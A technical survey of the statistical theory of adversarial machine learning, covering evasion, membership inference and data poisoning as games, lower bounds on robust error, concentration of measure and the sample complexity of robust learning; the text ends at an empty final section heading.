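# The statistical theory of adversarial examples, privacy attacks and data poisoning

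## The three attacks and the statistics needed to analyse them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A learning system extracts a rule from examples, its training data, and applies the rule to new inputs. In *evasion*, an attacker tampers with the new inputs, producing what researchers call adversarial examples. In *poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data. In a *privacy attack*, the attacker alters nothing and uses the system's outputs to learn facts about the people whose data went into it.

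These attacks are older than today's AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, traces the evasion of spam filters back to 2004 and poisoning to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. It also notes that cryptographers can often prove a system secure under stated conditions, whereas no such proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and most defences are trusted because they have worked so far. Statistical theory can still establish, under fixed rules, the best any attacker can do or the least damage any defence must accept.

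In an evasion attack, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign may cause a vision system to mistake it for a speed limit sign, though drivers still read it correctly. Privacy attacks can reveal whether someone's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was included has learned the neighbour's diagnosis. Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from incoming mail, was the target of a poisoning attack around 2016. Spammers sent millions of messages meant to mislead the filter so that later malicious messages would get through.

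### The attacks as games

Calling a model "robust" means little unless we specify what the attacker may do. Theorists therefore describe each attack as a game, an idea borrowed from cryptography. A game is a random experiment with a fixed order of moves and a winning condition, and its rules are the *threat model*.

The evasion game starts with a test example, an input x with its correct label y, drawn from a probability distribution D. The attacker sees x and y. The attacker also sees the classifier's internal parameters in the *white-box* version, but can only submit inputs and see the outputs in the *black-box* version. The attacker picks a replacement x′ from the *perturbation set* of x, for example all inputs within distance r, and wins if the classifier gives x′ any label other than y. The *robust error* is the probability that a perfect attacker wins, which equals the ordinary error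 rate when r = 0.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes the winning condition above from two others. One compares the classifier's answer on x′ with its answer on x, and the other compares it with the correct label of x′. All three conditions agree if the classifier was right about x and the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, as when the two images look alike to people. They can differ once r is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8. An attacker may also need one particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls this a *targeted* attack, and an attack in which any wrong label will do *untargeted*. It argues more broadly that the game has to match a realistic threat. For example, someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can also pull the sign down, which no theorem about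 r covers.

The standard privacy game is *membership inference*, which *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) sets out in full. A challenger, the party running the experiment, draws n training examples independently from D and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks a record z at random from the training examples; if it lands tails, the challenger draws z fresh from D. The challenger then trains the model and gives the attacker the model, z, the training algorithm, n and D. The attacker wins by correctly guessing how the coin landed. Since blind guessing wins half the time, the usual score is the *advantage*, 2·Pr[win] − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attack that always wins.

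Advantage is an average, so it can be small even when an attack fully exposes some people. An attack that identifies one member in a hundred with certainty and guesses at random for everybody else wins 50.25% of the time, an advantage of 0.005, although the people it identifies have lost their privacy entirely. Researchers therefore report how many members an attack detects at a very low rate of false alarms, a practice Salem and colleagues trace to the same concern. The measured risk also depends on how z is chosen. Choosing z at random measures the risk to a typical person, while an attacker who may choose z will pick outliers.

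In the poisoning game, the challenger draws a clean sample of n examples from D, the attacker inspects the sample and replaces up to ηn of the examples, and the learner trains on the result. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) lists weaker attackers who may only flip labels, only add examples or only remove them. Statisticians study further variants called contamination models, some of which require the attacker to commit before seeing the data. Attackers also differ in what they know. The label-flipping attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) knows the class of models the victim will use but not the training procedure or the resulting weights.

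A poisoner aims either to raise the error on fresh test examples in general or to cause a mistake on one chosen input. In the second case, the attacker knows the input before corrupting the training data, but the learner does not. The training data therefore depends on the test example, whereas classical learning theory assumes the two are independent. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business that feeds fake likes and shares to a social network to promote its content to specific users.

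Evasion changes the test input, poisoning changes the training sample, and membership inference only observes the model's output. A *backdoor* attack trains a behaviour into the model and activates it with a trigger in the test input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training sample and the test input.

### Error and sample size without an attacker

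To measure the effect of an attack, we need a baseline, which is the learner's performance when nobody interferes. In that case the training sample consists of n independent draws (x, y) from D. The *error* of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh draw, and its *training error* is the fraction of the sample that it gets wrong. The learner works with a class of candidate classifiers. The problem is *realizable* if some classifier in the class has error zero. The *agnostic* case drops this assumption, and the learner only has to achieve an error within γ of the lowest in the class. The *sample complexity* is the number of examples the learner needs to reach its target γ with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D may be, where δ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

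Richer classes need more examples. Counting classifiers cannot measure the richness of an infinite class, so the right measure is the *VC dimension* v (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the class can label in all 2^v ways. For example, thresholds on a line are rules of the form "answer 1 if x ≥ t, otherwise 0". A single point can get either label, depending on t. Two points a < b cannot get every pair of labels, because no threshold gives 1 to a and 0 to b. Thresholds therefore have v = 1. Linear classifiers on d input coordinates have v = d + 1.

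Suppose the correct labels follow a threshold t*, and the learner puts its own threshold anywhere between the highest training point with label 0 and the lowest with label 1. Its error exceeds γ only if no training point fell in the stretch of probability γ just below t*, or none fell in the same-sized stretch just above. Each event has probability (1 − γ)^n, which is at most e^(−γn), so the probability that either occurs is at most 2e^(−γn). The sample complexity of learning a threshold with error at most γ and confidence 1 − δ is therefore at most ln(2/δ)/γ, which is 369 examples for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

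For a general class in the realizable case, the number of examples needed is of order (v + log(1/δ))/γ. Any learner that outputs a classifier from the class with no training errors comes within a factor of log(1/γ) of this number, according to a theorem from the 1980s that *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states alongside the lower bound. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) removed the extra factor. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to γ. The algorithm that removed the factor is *improper*, as *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) explains, meaning that it may output a classifier from outside the class.

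No learner can improve on that order. One version of the hard case, from *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), uses v points that the class can label in every way. It puts probability 1 − 4γ on one point and spreads the remaining 4γ evenly over the other v − 1. A sample of (v − 1)/(8γ) examples contains, on average, at most half of these v − 1 points. The labels in the sample don't help predict the labels of the unseen points, since every combination is possible. The unseen points have total probability at least 2γ on average, and guessing their labels gets half of that wrong, so the expected error is at least γ.

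In the agnostic case the numerator stays the same and γ² replaces γ. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that a learner that minimises training error attains this order. The square comes from sampling noise. In the realizable case, a learner can discard a candidate at its first mistake, and a candidate with error γ makes one about every 1/γ examples. In the agnostic case, a learner has to tell an error of, for example, 30% from one of 31%, and the noise in an observed proportion shrinks only as 1/√n. With v = 10, γ = 1% and δ = 5%, and ignoring constants, the formulas give about 1,300 examples for the realizable case and 130,000 for the agnostic case.

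Both guarantees assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) observe in *SoK* that most attacks work by breaking this assumption, during training or afterwards. The guarantees also cover only average error. A classifier with almost perfect test accuracy may be wrong throughout a region where natural inputs rarely fall, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs from that region.

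### Telling two distributions apart

Membership inference is a statistical test. The attacker sees an output and must decide whether it came from a distribution P (the record was absent) or Q (the record was present). A *false positive* is answering "present" when the record was absent, and its probability is α. A *false negative* is answering "absent" when the record was present, and its probability is β, so the true-positive rate is 1 − β. The attacker can make either error rate zero by always giving the same answer, but keeping both low is difficult.

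The *total variation distance* TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. For densities p and q, it equals half the integral of |p − q|. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. If a test answers "present" on a set A of outputs, its error probabilities add up to α + β = P(A) + 1 − Q(A). The smallest possible sum is 1 − TV, reached when A consists of the outputs with q > p. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the smallest possible chance of error is ½(1 − TV), the form used in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. With one toss of a coin equally likely to be either of the two above, the best guess about which coin it is will be correct 55% of the time. In the membership game, TV is the highest advantage that any attacker can have.

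A single distance does not show how much one error rate must rise for the other to fall. That requires the *likelihood ratio* q/p, which measures how much more likely an output is under the second explanation than under the first. By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, no test with a false-positive rate of at most α has a higher true-positive rate than the test that answers "present" whenever the ratio exceeds a cutoff k, with k chosen to make the false-positive rate exactly α (a coin toss settles ties). To prove this, let s(z) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio test answers "present" on output z, and t(z) the same probability for any competitor. Since s is 1 where q > kp and 0 where q < kp, and t always lies between 0 and 1, the product (s − t)(q − kp) is never negative. Integrating it shows that the likelihood-ratio test's true-positive rate minus the competitor's is at least k times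 the same difference in false-positive rates, which is not negative because the competitor's false-positive rate is at most α.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines the *trade-off function* as the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach with a false-positive rate of at most α, as a function of α. It equals 1 − α when P and Q are identical, and a lower curve means that they are easier to tell apart. Differential privacy, which requires that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the output, is equivalent to a lower bound on this curve.

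The most useful example is the test of a normal distribution N(0, 1) against the shifted N(μ, 1), using one observation z. The likelihood ratio is exp(μz − μ²/2), which increases with z, so the best test is to report "present" when z exceeds a cutoff c. A false-positive rate of α requires c = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The trade-off function is the probability that z falls below c under the shifted distribution, which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ). Equivalently, the best true-positive rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ). With μ = 1 and α = 1%, the cutoff is 2.33 and the true-positive rate is Φ(−1.33), or about 9%.

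| Shift μ | Best accuracy at even odds | True positives at α = 1% | True positives at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 69% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 93% | 75% | 46% |

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private, because at μ = 3 an attacker can keep both error rates down to about 0.07.

*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) considers a mechanism that nearly always outputs a constant but occasionally outputs one randomly chosen record in full. The mechanism looks safe on average scores because each person's record is so rarely released. But when a record is released, the attacker is certain, and this appears at the left end of the trade-off function, where detections occur at a false-positive rate of zero.

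### The two-point argument

Most proofs that a defence cannot exist use the same distance, total variation (TV). Suppose a method has to produce an answer from data, and the losses of any answer in two possible situations add up to at least Δ. This is the separation condition in *Lecture 7* (Han, 2021). If the data have distribution P in one situation and Q in the other, the two distributions share an overlap of probability 1 − TV, on which the method cannot distinguish the situations. Its expected losses therefore add up to at least Δ(1 − TV), and in one of the situations its expected loss is at least half of that. If an attacker can make the situations look identical, TV is zero and every method has an expected loss of at least Δ/2 in one of them.

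In an evasion attack, suppose the attacker can move an input by a distance of up to r. If two inputs with different correct labels lie less than 2r apart, the attacker can move either one to their midpoint. The classifier has to give a single answer there, so it will be wrong for at least one of the two inputs.

The poisoning version uses the fact that the total variation distance TV between P and Q is the smallest probability of X ≠ Y over all ways of jointly drawing X from P and Y from Q. An attacker who can change slightly more than a fraction TV of a large sample can therefore almost always make a sample from one distribution look like a sample from the other. University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) applies this to estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known spread. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 are at total variation distance 0.05 when their means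 differ by 0.125. If an attacker can change a little over 5% of the data, any estimator is therefore off by at least 0.063 for one of the two distributions. Collecting more data does not help, because the number of points the attacker can change grows in proportion to the sample.

In membership inference the argument works for the defence, since the party facing two indistinguishable situations is the attacker.

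### Confidence bounds from repeated trials

All these quantities are probabilities, which an experimenter has to estimate from counts. Suppose an attack flags 92 of 1,000 randomly chosen members, and we want a lower limit on its true-positive rate. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934), Clopper and Pearson showed how to find limits for a proportion in a population from the count in a random sample. Their lower limit is the proportion at which a count of 92 or more would have probability exactly 5%, which here is about 7.7%. At any smaller proportion, a count that high would be even less likely, so an experimenter who always reports this limit overstates the true rate at most 5% of the time.

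Proofs often use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a cruder bound but has a simple formula. After k successes in m trials, the true proportion is at least k/m − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), with confidence 1 − δ. For the same counts, this lower bound is 5.3%.

When an event never occurs in m trials, the exact upper limit on its probability p at confidence level 1 − δ solves (1 − p)^m = δ, which makes the limit roughly ln(1/δ)/m. A thousand trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.3% at 95% confidence. The calculation requires independent trials, and it bounds the success rate only of the attack the experimenter ran, so a better attack may succeed more often.

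## The lowest error any classifier can reach when test inputs are altered

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error any classifier can reach without an attacker, even if the learner knows the distribution D exactly. It is above zero only if the same input can occur with different labels. The *robust Bayes error* is the lowest robust error any classifier can reach against a given attacker, and more data or better training cannot reduce it. It can be above zero even if every input has a single correct label, because the attacker may be able to move inputs of different classes to the same point.

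### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two equally likely classes in d dimensions are centred at θ and −θ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. An attacker can move each input a Euclidean distance of up to r, where r < ‖θ‖. The robust Bayes error is then Φ(−(‖θ‖ − r)/σ).

A classifier that chooses the class with the nearer centre reaches this error. Its boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. For inputs from the class at θ, the signed distance to the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, is normally distributed with mean ‖θ‖ and standard deviation σ. The attacker succeeds when this distance is less than r, which happens with probability Φ(−(‖θ‖ − r)/σ).

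No classifier does better, because an attacker can ignore the classifier and shift every input a distance r in the direction from its own class's centre to the other's. This leaves two Gaussian classes whose centres lie ‖θ‖ − r from the origin. The lowest error for telling them apart, ½(1 − TV), is the same expression.

If ‖θ‖ = 3σ, the lowest possible error in any number of dimensions is 0.13% without an attacker, 2.3% when the attacker has r = σ, and 16% when r = 2σ.

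In this example the same boundary is best for every r. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows that the best boundary changes with r when the attacker's limits have a different shape from the noise. Many studies of images use the *ℓ∞ attack*, which may change every coordinate (the brightness of a pixel, for example) by up to r. The best such attack on Gaussian classes moves each coordinate of the two centres towards zero by r, or to zero if it is closer than that.

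For example, let σ = 1, and let θ have one coordinate equal to 2 and 400 coordinates equal to 0.1. Without an attacker, the best classifier weights every coordinate by its mean and has an error of 0.23%. An ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.1 raises its error to 9.0%, because 400 small changes add up. A classifier that uses only the coordinate with mean 2 has an error of 2.9% under the attack, which is the robust Bayes error, but its error without the attack is 2.3%, about ten times that of the first classifier.

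### Pairing inputs that the attacker can merge

Bhagoji and colleagues also found the robust Bayes error for any two equally likely classes. Two inputs of opposite classes *conflict* if the attacker can turn both into the same point, which is possible when they lie within 2r of each other. By the two-point argument, a classifier under attack gets at most one of them right.

Let X be an input from one class and Y an input from the other, drawn jointly so that they conflict as often as possible. The *optimal transport cost* C is the probability that they do not conflict. Here the cost is 0 if X and Y conflict and 1 otherwise. The theorem is that the robust Bayes error equals ½(1 − C). When r = 0, only identical inputs conflict, so C is the smallest possible probability that X ≠ Y. This is the total variation distance TV, and the formula becomes the familiar ½(1 − TV).

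Conflicting pairs have probability 1 − C and each causes at least one error, so the error rates of the two classes add up to at least 1 − C. To complete the proof, we need a classifier whose error rates add up to no more than this. For a finite set of equally likely inputs, we can connect every two conflicting inputs with an edge. The resulting graph is bipartite, so by Kőnig's theorem the largest number of conflicting pairs with no input in common equals the smallest number of inputs that together touch every edge. A classifier can get all the other inputs right, since no two of them conflict.

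Suppose the data are four images of a 3 and four of a 7, and one badly written 3 conflicts with three of the 7s. All three conflicts involve the same 3, so only one pair can be chosen without reusing an image. The lowest robust error is one in eight, reached by a classifier that gets only that 3 wrong.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives an equivalent formula for C that extends the definition of total variation. For an attacker with reach r, C is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A′) over all sets A, where A′ contains every point within 2r of A. Robust classification is therefore possible if one class occupies a region well away from the other class. Dohmatob stresses that this limit comes from the geometry of the classes alone, and applies even when some classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

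### The limits computed for images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest robust error for three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset, they chose two classes and took 2,000 training images per class. They measured the distance between every two images of opposite classes, marked the conflicts and solved the pairing problem. They then attacked robustly trained neural networks on the same data.

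The networks' errors were above the theoretical minimum, and the gap grew with r, the largest Euclidean distance by which an attacker can alter an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Training stopped working beyond r = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. It failed at the smallest r on CIFAR-10 even though that dataset's images are the furthest apart and an attacker needs a much larger r there than on the other two to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

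For ℓ∞ attacks, the minimum error was zero at almost every r. It jumped to 50% at r = 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey square. On CIFAR-10, the minimum error rose above zero only beyond r = 0.2, while defences at the time worked only up to r = 0.1.

These minimums apply only to the sampled images. On average, a minimum computed from a sample is no higher than the one for the whole distribution, and it may be much lower, because the best classifier for a sample can fit that sample's chance features. A result of zero means that some classifier classifies all 4,000 images correctly under attack, so the networks' errors on these images are avoidable. It does not show that any classifier could do as well on new images.

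### More classes and other losses

With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to merge three or more inputs at once. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, handle this with a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities q that the classifier, which may randomise its answers, is right about each input under attack. For every group of inputs from different classes that the attacker can turn into one common point, the values of q must add up to at most 1. The lowest robust error is 1 minus the largest weighted average of q that these constraints allow.

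Randomising a classifier's answers does not lower the minimum error with two classes, but it can with three. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, one from each class. If the attacker can turn all three into the same point, their q values add up to at most 1, and the lowest error is 2/3. If the attacker can merge any two of them but not all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two candidates at each shared point is right half the time, which gives the lowest possible error, 1/2. In the same case, a classifier that never randomises can get only one of the three right, so its error is at least 2/3.

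The number of groups grows quickly, but leaving out the larger ones only removes constraints, so the result is still a valid lower bound. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 3, Dai and colleagues counted 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and none of them changed the bound.

They also tested a network trained with TRADES, a standard robust training method, on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. Its robust error was never much below 60% at a distance where the lowest possible error is close to zero. Always answering "plane" gives an error of 67%. Larger networks reduced the error a little at small distances but not at larger ones.

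One possible explanation is that networks usually minimise *cross-entropy* in training instead of the error rate, which changes in jumps and so gives the training procedure no direction to follow. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computed the lowest possible cross-entropy for two classes under attack. Trained networks came closer to this minimum than to the minimum error rate, though they still missed it at larger r. The choice of loss therefore explains part of the gap.

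*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to any number of classes and any convex loss. For cross-entropy, the constraints on q stay the same, and the program maximises the average of ln q. If two equally likely inputs conflict, the best choice is q = ½ for both, which gives a minimum error rate of 0.5 and a minimum cross-entropy of ln 2 (about 0.69). The minimum error rate is always a valid but weaker lower bound on cross-entropy. The paper's test on real images used only 200 MNIST digits, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence of how good today's networks are.

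### Why a small error region is close to most inputs

A different argument, that adversarial examples are inevitable, starts from the errors trained classifiers make even without an attacker. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, trace this argument to 2018 work by Gilmer and colleagues on inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

The calculation is simplest when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a region E of probability α. The attacker can cause an error whenever the input lies within r of E. By the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which dates from the 1970s, this happens with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r), whatever the shape of E. The original proofs start from a sphere, where a round cap has the smallest area within a given distance of it among all regions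 of the same size. They then use the fact that a few coordinates of a random point on a very high-dimensional sphere are almost normally distributed.

The region that grows most slowly is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For α = 1%, E could consist of all inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate, and each of these is within 2.33 of E. Any other error region with the same probability is also within 2.33 of at least half of all inputs. At r = 4.65, the attacker wins on at least 99% of inputs.

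A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A typical standard normal input with that many coordinates has a length of about √3072, or 55, so a change of 2.33 is about 4% of its length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates and a typical length of 388, but the required change is still 2.33. In high dimensions, a change that is tiny compared with the input is enough to reach an error, a phenomenon called *concentration of measure*.

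Other researchers extended the argument beyond spheres and normal distributions. Mahloujifar and co-authors had earlier proved a theorem that covers any distribution. They define the *concentration function* as the smallest probability that a region of probability α can have after it expands by r in every direction. No classifier with error α has a robust error below that value. Fawzi and colleagues considered images that a program generates from normally distributed random numbers. If changing those numbers by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L, half the images lie within 2.33L of an error region of probability 1%. Shafahi and colleagues reached similar conclusions under other assumptions.

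### Testing the inevitability argument

The argument requires a nonzero error, since the bound is zero when α = 0. This is a weak assumption for trained classifiers, because the required distance grows slowly as the error shrinks. With an error of one in a million, half of all inputs are still within 4.75 of a mistake. To keep the robust error below 10% at r = 2.33, a classifier's ordinary error must be below 0.015%.

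This is consistent with the formula for two Gaussian classes. If ‖θ‖ = 10σ and r = 2.33σ, the robust Bayes error is less than one in a trillion, but that is the error of the best classifier. Each class is itself a Gaussian cloud, so if a classifier is wrong on 1% of each class, an attacker can make it err on at least half of the inputs. Robust classification of such data is possible, but it requires an ordinary error far below 1%.

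The argument also requires a concentrated distribution. Suppose instead that the inputs form 100 equally likely tight clusters, each much further than r from the others. A classifier that is wrong on all of one cluster and right on the rest has an error of 1% with or without the attacker.

To find out which case real images resemble, Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for regions that contain a given share of the images and grow as little as possible when expanded. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the dense parts of the data with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the estimate converges to the true concentration function if the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates. On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.9% of test images that expands to contain 18.1% when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. Under Euclidean changes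 of 0.49, another region grew only from 5.1% to 5.8% of test images.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead and found regions that grow even less. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they estimated that the best possible robust accuracy is above 93%, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%. By their estimate, the robust error that concentration alone makes unavoidable is therefore less than 7%.

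Both studies show only that suitable error regions exist. Mahloujifar and colleagues caution that learning a classifier with such a region may be much harder, or even infeasible. The concentration function also does not account for labels, although a real classifier's mistakes depend on them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that labels are essential for estimating the limit. According to *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), the approach of Fawzi and colleagues needs the classes to lie close together in the space of random numbers from which the program generates images, which rules out some realistic image distributions.

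### Trained models compared with the limits

The table compares the estimated minimum errors with the errors of trained models. In the ℓ∞ rows, the minimum applies to classifiers with about the same ordinary error as the trained network, 1.4% for MNIST and 14% for CIFAR-10. The Euclidean rows use the best models with a mathematical proof of robustness, and their error rates include every input for which the proof fails.

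| Images and permitted change | Estimated minimum robust error | Trained model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 8.3% | 10.7% | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29% | 53% | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
| MNIST, Euclidean, 2.0 | 0% | 44% | Dai and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 1.0 | 0% | 60% | Dai and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 2.0 | 0% | 80% | Dai and colleagues |

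The MNIST network in the first row is close to the estimated limit. The ℓ∞ figures for trained networks date from 2018. Training methods have improved since, so the 53% overstates the present gap on CIFAR-10. The estimated minimum of 29% is probably also too high, given how much the half-space method lowered the earlier estimate for the same attack.

Dai and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the networks cannot represent the best classifier or because training fails to find it. Both could apply even to images the network has trained on. New images are harder still, because a real learner has to infer the distribution from a limited number of examples.

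## How many training examples robust classification needs

Even when a classifier with low robust error exists, a learner has to find it from n training examples. On some distributions, requiring robustness multiplies the number of examples needed. But two papers proved in 2026 that, for a guarantee that holds on every distribution, robustness increases this number by at most a constant factor.

### Two Gaussian classes with unknown centres

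Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied the two Gaussian classes of the previous section, centred at θ and −θ, but with a learner that does not know θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to r. A single training example can then be enough for an ordinary error of 1%, while on the order of r²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%. With fewer than order r²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm achieves a robust error noticeably better than guessing.

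Suppose d = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. The learner multiplies each training input by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results to get weights w, an estimate of θ. It classifies a new input x by the sign of the score w·x, the sum of the products of their coordinates. After one example, each weight is the true value of 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 20. Each weight is therefore a poor estimate, but the score combines a million of them. For inputs from the class at θ, the score averages about 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 400,000, so the classifier is wrong on only 0.6% of inputs.

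The attacker moves every coordinate by r in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After training on one example, the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values average about 16. With r = 0.25, an eightieth of the noise already in each coordinate, the attack lowers the score by about 4,000,000, and the classifier gets practically every input wrong.

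More examples reduce the noise in the weights and therefore the effect of the attack. In this example, the averaging learner reaches a robust error of 1% after 26 examples if r = 0.25 and after 100 if r = 0.5, roughly the fourfold increase expected if the number of examples needed grows in proportion to r². A classifier with θ itself as its weights would withstand either attack on practically every input, so the only difficulty is learning θ.

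To show that no other algorithm does much better, Schmidt and colleagues draw the coordinates of θ from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of each coordinate is normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). If all d estimates are smaller than r in absolute value, the attacker can subtract them from every input of the class at θ and add them to every input of the other class. Given the sample, the two classes then have identical distributions, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The bound contains a logarithm because the largest of the d estimates is about √(2 ln d) times their standard deviation.

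By this argument, with the numbers above and r = 0.5, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least 49% after three examples. The attack shifts all inputs of a class by the same amount and does not depend on the classifier, so it works equally well against every model trained on that sample.

### Experiments on images

Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the gap in real data, using *adversarial training*, the most common defence against evasion. Each step attacks the current network on some training images and then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. This approximately minimises the robust error on the training sample.

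On CIFAR-10, their network learned to classify the whole training set correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% with one. The network could therefore represent a robust classifier for its training images, but its robustness did not carry over to new ones. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

They then trained networks on subsets of different sizes. The networks needed far more images to reach a given accuracy with an attacker than without one. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy.

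To explain why MNIST was easier, they analysed a second model, in which every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite typical patterns, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%. Linear classifiers need order r²d/log d examples to resist an attack of size r, and no linear classifier can resist it once r exceeds 3τ. A nonlinear classifier needs only one example, because it can first round every coordinate to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1.

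Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. MNIST networks with a built-in thresholding step needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the step made no significant difference.

In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) also found that robust models need more examples than accurate ones, and that the number rises with the dimension of the data. They caution that most of the theory rests on simple artificial distributions like these two, and that most experiments use only images.

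### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, and in 2019 two groups showed that most of the extra examples that robust classification needs can be unlabelled. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used *self-training* in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust classifier on the guessed labels.

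They analysed the Gaussian model with the noise set so that n₀ labelled examples bring the ordinary error down to a third. Self-training then reaches a robust error of 0.1% with the same n₀ labels and order n₀r²√(d/n₀) unlabelled examples. Without unlabelled data, a learner needs about that many labelled examples. Guessed labels suffice here because they are right more often than wrong, so the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, gets closer to the direction of θ as the sample grows. However, their theorem requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding theorem requires labelled ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proved a similar result.

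Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection to CIFAR-10. Accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for TRADES, the robust training method they built on. On SVHN, removing the labels from 531,000 extra training images lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Irrelevant unlabelled images make the method less efficient. In the Gaussian model, if only a tenth of the unlabelled data is relevant, the learner needs ten times as many relevant examples.

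More data does not always narrow the gap in accuracy on unaltered inputs between robustly and ordinarily trained classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared linear classifiers of both kinds on unaltered Gaussian inputs, using a linear loss instead of the error rate. If r is smaller than every coordinate of the class centre, the gap in loss first grows with n and later shrinks. With σ = 20, centre coordinates of size 1 and r = 0.5, their formula predicts that the gap grows until n is at least 600. If r exceeds every coordinate, the gap keeps growing as n increases.

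### Why adversarial training can fail

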